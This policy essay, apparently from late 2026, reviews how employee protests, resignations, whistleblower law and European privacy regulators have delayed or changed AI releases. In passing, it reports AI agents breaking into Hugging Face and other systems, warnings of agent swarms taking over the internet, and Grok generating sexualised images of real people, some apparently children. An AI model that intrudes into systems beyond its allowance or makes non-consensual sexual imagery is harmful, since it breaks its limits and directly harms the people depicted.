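
OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December 2025, then postponed the feature, known as "adult mode". In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who opposed the feature. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. In March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely after concerns from staff and investors. The staff objections may have mattered less than they seem to, because OpenAI was also dropping side projects at the time and had trouble telling adults from children reliably.

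### Project Maven and the limits of collective protest

Project Maven began in 2017 as a US Defense Department programme to automatically identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google supplied software under a contract that most of its employees learned about only in early 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

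The protest very probably caused this decision. Gizmodo reported that Greene told employees the backlash had been terrible for the company. Leaked emails showed that Google had expected the work to grow from about $15 million to as much as $250 million a year, so it gave up more than a small contract. But Google completed the work it had already agreed to, and the Pentagon continued using AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir.

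A smaller group delayed a feature that year by refusing to build it. Bloomberg reported that nine Google engineers declined to work on an "air gap", which physically separates computers from other networks and which Google needed to win sensitive government contracts. A senior executive then told staff that the company would postpone the feature. Nine people could delay it because they had the specific skills it required and work on it had not yet begun. Google later found other ways to build the air gap and now sells an air-gapped version of its cloud.

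Google's staff have had less success since the Maven protest. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. In 2025 it removed the pledge against weapons work that it had adopted after the Maven protest.

In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not allow the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their employers to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Within days it added explicit wording against surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that the original deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy. Many users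 were deleting the ChatGPT app in protest at the time, so the staff letter was only one source of pressure. In April *The Information* reported that Google had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work.

The Maven protesters had several advantages over those of 2026. They were objecting to one Google contract, which was small compared with the company's other business, and Google had not yet committed itself to military work. By 2026 several developers were competing for defence contracts, and each could expect a competitor to accept whatever it refused.

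### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Dario Amodei left OpenAI, where he was vice president of research, in December 2020. He and several former colleagues founded Anthropic the following year. He has since said they left because they had their own view of how to build AI safely, and that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 when they left, and it is not known to have delayed or restricted any later model because of their departure.

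The founders did change a release at their new company. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company did not want to speed up competition by showing what such a model could do. It launched Claude on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, when its model was no longer far ahead of what the public could use. Anthropic was a small company without a consumer business, so it might have needed some of that time anyway. But it gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, a large commercial sacrifice.

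Anthropic may also have hastened OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and told staff to launch their own within weeks. If this account is right, rumours of a model that Anthropic was holding back led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner, and ChatGPT in turn led Google to release Bard.

Amodei thinks the overall effect of Anthropic's strategy is good. In his November essay, he calls it a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This would let employees influence a developer they had never worked for. He does not name any release that changed as a result.

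Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the hiring effect plausible but argues that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not they care about them, which could mislead competitors about what recruits want. His larger objection is that Anthropic encourages others to build more powerful AI as well as safer AI, and that even its own safety standards are far too low.

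Safety frameworks are the best evidence for Amodei's view. OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI was already forming a team for the purpose. Anthropic's example probably affected the form and timing of these documents, but the other companies might have published frameworks without it.

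### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid in his communications" with it. The board controlled the company through a nonprofit and had no duty to maximise profits, so in principle it could put safety before revenue. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

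Staff have used their collective power over an AI developer most effectively at OpenAI, where they reversed the decision to fire Sam Altman made by the board that was meant to restrain the company. Some were loyal to Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly. They also stood to lose a great deal of money if a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, fell through.

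The dispute had some connection with safety, though people disagree about how much. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in 2022, for example, Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three new GPT-4 features, but Toner found that it had approved only one. However, a law firm hired by the new board concluded that the previous board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

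The GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT, was the only release that clearly changed. OpenAI had promised to open it in November 2023, but told developers on 1 December that unexpected events had kept the company busy. The store opened on 10 January 2024. Disruption is the obvious explanation for the delay, and no evidence connects the delay with safety.

### The end of the Superalignment team

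OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. It gave the team four years and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to remove Altman and then changed his mind, led the team with Jan Leike. Both announced their departure on 14 May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

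Leike gave his reasons on 17 May. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, his team had struggled to get computing power, and "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the promised 20%. The promise did not specify how much the team would receive each year, so OpenAI could have intended to provide most of it later, but that became impossible once it dissolved the team.

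OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before the two men announced their departure, so their leaving could not have affected the launch. In July the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week, and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the people involved.

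OpenAI did delay one part of the product, GPT-4o's new voice mode. It had planned to offer the mode to some customers within weeks, but in June it said it needed another month to improve the model's ability to refuse certain content and to prepare its computers for millions of users. The first customers got access on 30 July, and most paying users waited until September. The delay came soon after Leike's criticism, which may have made OpenAI more careful, but the company's stated reasons are enough to explain it.

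The departures had a more visible effect on how OpenAI supervised releases. On 28 May, 11 days after Leike's statement, the board created the Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member until September 2024, when OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay a launch. Complaints about hurried testing continued, and in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers were given days to examine new models, down from months.

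### Later departures

OpenAI has since disbanded two more teams concerned with the effects of its work. In October 2024 it dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. In February 2026 *Platformer* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which had promoted the company's stated purpose among staff and the public. OpenAI called the Mission Alignment change a routine reorganisation. Several people who left OpenAI or Anthropic have publicly explained why.

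| Who left | Reason they gave | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Wanted to work independently, and thought that neither OpenAI nor any other developer was ready for human-level AI | None known |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, late 2024 | Feared the pace of development, with no developer having solved alignment | None known |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions | None known |
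| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Objected to advertising in ChatGPT | None; OpenAI's test of advertisements continued |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Thought that both OpenAI and Anthropic were acting irresponsibly | None directly; Amodei called for a slowdown four days later |

Coxon's resignation received by far the most attention. Like Leike, he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years across the two companies and had joined Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). He left the industry when he decided that Anthropic was no better. He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

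Coxon's former colleagues did not dispute his main point. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quoted Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and complained that Amodei had then published a plan to keep building.

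Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Coxon probably affected the timing, but Amodei already had other reasons to speak. He had signed a public letter about pacing AI in July, and Anthropic had disclosed the last of four break-ins by its models the day after Coxon resigned. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, a time when accusations of recklessness could be especially damaging.

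Anthropic's delay to pretraining followed in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei attributing the delay to a new and higher standard for security and alignment. Coxon had worked on pretraining, and his criticism may have contributed. But Amodei's explanation did not mention him, and nobody has published the internal discussions that could show a connection.

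### Exit agreements

Many former employees could not speak as freely as Coxon. On 17 May 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the promise itself. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, a stake they had already earned that could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign, believing this would cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

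Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise. Anthropic acknowledged in July that some of its severance agreements had included similar terms and said it would not enforce them.

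The people who spoke to the press succeeded quickly and completely, but their success concerned OpenAI's contracts and had no known effect on a model. Because of those contracts, former employees' silence before May 2024 is poor evidence that they approved of the company's releases.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other methods had failed.

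### Microsoft's image generator

A whistleblower at Microsoft led the company to change a product that was already on sale. Shane Jones, an engineer, had tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time and found that it readily produced violent and sexualised pictures. He reported this internally in December 2023 and asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, but the company did not. On 6 March 2024 he sent letters to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, and told CNBC what he had found. Two days later CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts mentioned in the network's report.

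The short interval makes another explanation unlikely. The change was small, since CNBC could still generate other violent images and Microsoft kept the product on sale. Any journalist with an account could repeat Jones's tests, an advantage most employees of AI developers lack. Someone worried about an unreleased model usually has only confidential documents or their own word to offer as evidence.

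### Whistleblower protection in California

California's SB 53, which also requires developers to publish safety frameworks, has protected some whistleblowers since 1 January 2026. A developer of frontier models may not punish these whistleblowers for reporting certain dangers, or use a contract or policy to stop them from doing so. The protection depends on three conditions.

- The employee's job must include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
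- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The report must go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate.

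Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report, and inform their directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal costs. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

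The law grants part of what the 2024 letter asked for, including the anonymous channel and the limits on contracts. It does not protect employees who go to the press. Coxon would probably have failed two of the law's conditions, because he worked on pretraining and made his accusations on social media. The people who tested GPT-4o would probably have met the condition on job role. But a report of hurried testing would have been protected only if the testing broke the law, for example by violating the company's published framework, or created a sufficiently serious danger. A general complaint that management favours products over safety, like Leike's, would not be enough.

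No publicly known whistleblower report under SB 53 has changed a release. This is weak evidence about the law's effect, because the reports are confidential and a company might quietly fix a problem to avoid being reported. The Attorney General must publish anonymised yearly summaries of the reports from 2027.

### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that the resulting systems could advance faster than people could understand or control them. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing such work. An early version had 1,171 signatories,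 and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 on 2 August.

Unlike the Maven protesters, who had opposed their managers, many of these signatories were managers themselves. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI's chief research officer. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company. Having so many senior signatories made the warning harder to dismiss, but it also suggests that the companies would give up little by agreeing to the request.

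The signatories did not ask any company to delay a model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that the ones he had spoken to did not want a pause, but wanted the option of one later, with a third party to support it. Some went further in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that coordinating to slow the race was necessary for survival.

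The break-ins did more than the letter to cause that summer's training pauses. Before the letter appeared, OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved in the Hugging Face attack. That model was never meant for the public, so deactivating it did not change a planned release.

Progress on the letter's request has been modest. The White House accord of September was voluntary. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small part of the international cooperation the signatories wanted. Neither step is known to have delayed a model, and the government has not yet built a system that could verify a slowdown across companies.

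### Failed norms or slow influence?

People who resign over safety have often failed to persuade their managers, so each departure is some evidence that a company's internal norms were too weak. A departure may also weaken those norms further, because the company loses someone who was willing to object. Leike's case fits this reading well. He lost the argument over computing power, his team was disbanded, and reports of hurried tests continued. But the public rarely hears about employees who win an argument and stay, so a list of resignations makes internal objections look less effective than they are.

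Departures may instead have a slow effect, through competitors, publicity and law. The legal route is the best documented. *Vox* exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, and *A Right to Warn* asked for protection the next month. California's legislature passed a bill with whistleblower rules that summer, but the governor vetoed it. A later California law, SB 53, took effect 19 months after the *Vox* report. Other industries had long had whistleblower laws, so legislators might have acted anyway, but former OpenAI employees gave them a concrete example and campaigned for protection.

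Influencing OpenAI through a competitor took longer. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and OpenAI partly halted work on Astra under its own safety framework in August 2026. Even if Anthropic's example deserves much of the credit for that framework, more than five years passed between the departure and the halt, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and many other models.

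The two readings are compatible. Norms can fail for the model that staff are worried about while their protest affects the rules for later models. Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly AI advances. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. The group is trying to influence policy, which can be slow because laws can take years to pass, but it wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible.

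Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, in November 2026, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

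Six days later, Anthropic announced that it was pausing general releases and delaying pretraining. An Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned the pretraining delay to Mills, so the article did not cause it, but the internal debate might have contributed to both decisions.

Keeping a model internal would satisfy only some of the worried employees. The spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the model that attacked Hugging Face alongside GPT-5.6 Sol was internal. If the companies stop releasing their strongest models, outside researchers will not be able to test them as customers, and the public will depend even more on staff to report what goes wrong.

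## Privacy and consumer law: the same product released differently by country

Staff who object to a launch can usually only try to persuade their managers, but a privacy regulator can order the company to stop. The order applies only in the regulator's jurisdiction, so a developer may sell a product in one country while withholding it from another. Such cases make it possible to compare launches of the same product in two jurisdictions, which is the most reliable kind of comparison.

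### What European privacy law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in the EU and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Britain kept a nearly identical law when it left the EU. The regulation governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Chatbot developers handle a great deal of it, both in the text they use for training and in what users type.

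Three parts of the law have affected releases:

- A company needs a lawful basis, one of six legal grounds for using personal data. One is consent. Another is a contract with the person, if the company needs the data to provide the service. Developers usually rely on a third, "legitimate interests", which requires that the company's interest in the data outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Those people then have a right to object.
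- If a planned use of data is likely to pose a high risk to people, the company must first write an impact assessment that describes the risks and the measures against them.
- A regulator can suspend the use of data. A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it, so such an order can take the whole product off the market.

A company with its European headquarters in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. For Google, Meta and X, this is the Irish Data Protection Commission. OpenAI had no recognised European headquarters until February 2024, so any national regulator could act against it.

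### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Italian regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) identifies the order as Decision No. 112. The Garante used its power to limit processing under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR (DataGuidance, *Italy*, 2023). The alleged violations included processing data without a lawful basis, informing users poorly and failing to protect children adequately.

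Altman replied that OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government, The Decoder (2023) reported, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On 12 April the regulator published its conditions for lifting the order. Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists them:

- a notice, shown before registration, on how ChatGPT uses data and what rights people have;
- consent or legitimate interests, instead of a contract, as the lawful basis for training on users' data;
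- a way for anyone to have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible;
- an easy way to object to the use of one's data, including for people who had never used ChatGPT;
- an age question at once, and a working age verification system by 30 September;
- a publicity campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after about four weeks. It had added the notice, an objection form, a setting to keep conversations out of training, and an age question. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted that OpenAI had last updated its privacy notice the day before.

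OpenAI did not fully meet every condition. It warned that it might be unable to correct false statements and told people to request deletion instead. The regulator had wanted users to declare that they were adults, but OpenAI also accepted users aged 13 or over who said they had a parent's consent. People who wanted to object had to supply detailed personal information and evidence from relevant prompts, ThePrint reported. Lewis Silkin also doubted that OpenAI had a valid basis for collecting its existing training data, and the new forms did not resolve that issue.

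The order clearly caused the withdrawal and very probably the changes, since OpenAI had sold ChatGPT for months without these features and added them within weeks of withdrawing it from Italy. The same regulation applied in France, Germany and Spain, where ChatGPT remained available, but Italy had a regulator that was willing to enforce it. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports the Italian authority's statement that OpenAI also gave some of the new information to people outside Europe.

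The regulator had much less success getting OpenAI to comply once ChatGPT was back. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million, partly because it found that OpenAI had never properly carried out the publicity campaign. The campaign was one of the few conditions due after the service's return, when OpenAI no longer needed to comply to get back into the market.

A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), it did so only because the Irish regulator had taken over responsibility for OpenAI before the Italian regulator made its final decision. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

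### Google's Bard

Google launched Bard in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023 and extended it to 180 countries and territories in May, but to no EU country. In June it told the Irish regulator that it would launch in the EU that week. The regulator's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said that his office had not received a detailed briefing or seen an impact assessment, according to Silicon Republic. Google postponed the launch.

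Bard reached the EU on 13 July, 114 days after it reached the US and UK. By then Google had given users more information about how it used their data and let them opt out of some uses, as Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) recounts. The Irish objection accounts for about the last month of the delay. Google chose the rest, perhaps because it expected questions from regulators or because of the same caution that had kept its earlier chatbots from the public. Translation does not explain the delay, since Bard already worked in English and English-speaking Ireland also had to wait.

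Bard's release in Britain shows how much depends on when a regulator asks questions. The ICO (2023), Britain's privacy regulator, wrote to Google on 15 June to request Bard's impact assessments, two days after news of the Irish objection and 86 days after the British launch. British users had access to Bard while the ICO waited for the assessments, although Irish users, under nearly the same law, did not.

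The Irish regulator never formally ordered Google to stop, but its objection had a legal obligation behind it. Launching without a required assessment would have been a breach, and Google could have been fined. In September 2024 it was still unclear whether Google had met that obligation. That month, the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into whether the company should have assessed PaLM 2, the model underlying Bard, before using Europeans' data to develop it.

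### Meta's assistant and its training data

In March 2024, Meta told the Irish regulator that it planned to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis. From 22 May, it sent users more than two billion notifications with a link to an objection form, and it planned to begin training in June.

On 14 June Meta announced it was pausing the plan. Accounts differ on how much choice it had. Meta called the regulator's intervention a request, while the Data Protection Commission, in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), welcomed a "decision by Meta" that followed intensive talks. No formal order is public. But the regulator could have gone to court, as it did against X less than two months later, so Meta had good reason to agree.

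Meta also announced that day that it would not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being, although the regulator's request had concerned only training. Fratta (2024), writing for Meta in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, explained that without local data the company could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience".

Nine months later Meta launched its AI assistant in Europe without that data, so the missing data had not made a launch impossible. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced a chat function in six languages for 41 European countries and blamed the delay on Europe's "complex regulatory system". According to The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features*, the model had not learned from EU users' data and could not create or edit images.

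Meta may have been waiting for legal clarity. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued its first general criteria for judging how companies train and deploy AI models, and Meta launched Meta AI in the EU three months later. But withholding a popular product also put pressure on regulators. Fratta asked whether Europe wants to "watch as the rest of the world benefits" in a post that reads partly as an appeal to European politicians. Both motives probably played a part. Meta AI launched in Britain in October 2024, five months before the EU, again under nearly the same law.

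The pause in training lasted about 11 months and produced clearer gains. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed before training began on 27 May 2025. Users got more notice, an easier objection form that worked inside the apps, and instructions for making all their old posts private. Meta also added measures to remove identifying details from the training data and filter the model's output. It had to report to the regulator on how well these changes worked. Days before training began, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop it.

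Under the final conditions, Meta still used public posts unless people objected, and it still relied on legitimate interests, as in its original plan. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had also widened the plan to include people's questions to Meta AI. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) therefore overstates the change when it argues that the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to the original plan. The changes did make it easier to refuse. This matters because, as the Hamburg Data Protection Authority (2025) warned, nobody can currently remove the influence of someone's data once a model has learned from it, so a later objection helps only with future training.

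### Llama models withheld from the EU

Meta made a broader withdrawal in July 2024, when it announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which can interpret images as well as text, in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the difficulty was training on European data under the GDPR, not the AI Act. Meta planned to release the same models in Britain. A Meta representative said European regulators were taking much longer than others to interpret existing law.

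Meta's licence bars companies and individuals based in the EU from building anything with the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2, 3.3 or 4, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. A company based elsewhere may build a product with these models and sell it in the EU, and may even have staff in its EU office do the work. No regulator is known to have asked for this exclusion, and its terms fit poorly with a concern for privacy. Any misuse of Europeans' data would be the same whether the company building the product was based in the EU or elsewhere. Meta also continued to offer its text-only Llama models in the EU, under the same privacy law.

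Meta's decision not to supply the models in the EU looks more like a tactical withdrawal than compliance with a duty. The burden fell on European developers, who could complain to their governments, while Meta lost little because it was giving the models away. Still, photographs raise harder privacy questions than text because they show faces, and withholding the licence in the EU may also have reduced Meta's legal exposure there.

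The exclusion continued with Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta changed course with Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model released on 10 August 2026, almost two years after the first multimodal Llama. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that applies worldwide. The GDPR was still in force, but by then Meta had been training on European posts for more than a year.

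### X's posts and the training of Grok

On 7 May 2024, X, the social network formerly called Twitter, started using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The setting that allowed this was on by default, and users who did not want it had to find it and turn it off.

The Irish regulator went to the High Court in August under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act. No lead regulator in Europe had done this before. Silicon Republic's *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order* (2024) explains that the section lets the regulator seek an order to "suspend, restrict or prohibit" processing when people's rights need urgent protection. X told the court that it might be unable to offer its service in Europe at all if the regulator won, according to Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data*.

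X never had to test that claim. On 8 August it gave the court an undertaking, a promise that a judge can enforce, to stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. It made the undertaking permanent on 4 September, and the Data Protection Commission (2024) ended the case. Although X agreed to the undertaking, it was legal compulsion in practice because the court could enforce it.

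Europeans kept access to both X and Grok throughout the case, and xAI released a test version of its next model, Grok-2, five days after the first undertaking. The case therefore changed what xAI could train on but did not visibly delay a release. It covered less than three months of posts. The wider legal question was still open in April 2025, when the Irish regulator began a new inquiry into how X used Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

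### Grok's sexualised images

In January 2026 the authorities acted on a different kind of harm, sexualized images of real people. In August 2025 xAI, which by then owned X, had launched an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for sexual content. In late December X added a button that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly beneath the original photographs. Some of the pictures showed children. xAI's usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, but xAI did not enforce the ban in its software.

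The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group did not see users' requests, so the total may include images of invented people and of adults who had consented.

Authorities in several countries responded within weeks, and X tightened its rules twice:

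- 2 January: India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images.
- 9 January: X limited image requests to Grok's public account to paying subscribers, but non-subscribers could still use the separate Grok app.
- 10 and 11 January: Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok. The Philippines followed in the middle of the month.
- 12 January: Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.
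- 14 January: California's attorney general announced an investigation. The same day, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.
- 26 January: the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.
- 17 February: the Irish privacy regulator opened an inquiry into X's use of personal data for such images.

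X applied the rule on editing photographs everywhere. It also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. Public anger, nervous advertisers or pressure from app stores could each explain a worldwide rule, but not one that applies only in countries with a relevant law. The company itself tied a function to local law, which is stronger evidence of the law's influence than any comparison of launch dates.

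The restrictions were incomplete. After X's announcement, Reuters journalists in the United States and Britain tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues. It produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests, often after the journalists had said that the person pictured did not consent. In a second round of tests in late January, it did so for 29 of 43 requests. Malaysia restored access after 12 days and Indonesia after about three weeks, both relying on assurances from X. The Philippines also lifted its block before the end of January.

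The EU then amended its AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators added the ban after the Grok scandal; it was not in the Commission's November 2025 proposal, known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December.

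The ban is separate from the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It targets the AI product itself, whereas the Digital Services Act mainly concerns how a platform manages risks. For prohibited practices, the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban is only days old, so it is too early to tell whether it will change a product, and it cannot explain what X did in January.

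### What users gained and how long they waited

The cases partly support a complaint technology companies often make, that such laws delay products without making them safer. Fratta called the Irish request "a step backwards for European innovation".

| Case | What acted on the company | What users gained | How long they waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | A binding order | A notice, an objection form, a training switch and an age question | About 4 weeks without the service |
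| Bard in the EU | A regulator's objection, backed by a legal duty | More information and some opt-outs | 114 days longer than US users, about 30 of them after the objection |
| Meta AI in Europe | Meta's own choice, after a request about training | Nothing known from the assistant's delay; easier objection and data filters from the pause in training | 9 months after Meta's announcement |
| Multimodal Llama in the EU | Meta's own choice | Nothing | Almost 2 years for European developers |
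| Grok's training on posts | A court case and an enforceable promise | An end to the use of 3 months of posts | No wait |
| Grok's images | Investigations, blocks and local bans | Limits on undressing real people | 12 days in Malaysia, about 3 weeks in Indonesia, about 2 weeks at most in the Philippines |

No privacy case is known to have made a model more truthful or less able to give dangerous help. Nobody has shown, for example, that Bard made fewer mistakes in Dublin in July than it had in London in March. The GDPR was not written for that purpose, so the fair test is whether people gained control over their data. They gained a modest amount, but an age check that accepts any answer keeps out few children, and an objection form helps only people who learn of it in time.

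The Italian order briefly disrupted programmers' work, according to a 2023 paper by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky that compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around the block increased. So some Italians kept using ChatGPT with little interruption, but without the protections that the regulator was negotiating for them.

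The longest waits in the table came from Meta's own decisions, so critics who blame the law alone overstate their case. By comparison, an official order kept ChatGPT out of Italy for four weeks, and the Irish regulator's objection delayed Bard by about a month. Meta's complaint about uncertainty still had some merit. Regulators sent it dozens of questions after it had briefed them in advance, and the Irish regulator accepts that applying the GDPR to this technology remains complex. Clear criteria in 2023 instead of December 2024 might have shortened Meta's wait, or at least prevented it from using uncertainty as an excuse.

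The law probably achieves more than the visible cases show. According to the Irish regulator, a number of companies added safeguards before launching in the EU, and when a company does this in time, there is no delay to report. The harm is easier to see with Grok's images than in disputes over training data. Removing a tool that digitally undresses strangers protects people directly, to the extent that the removal works.

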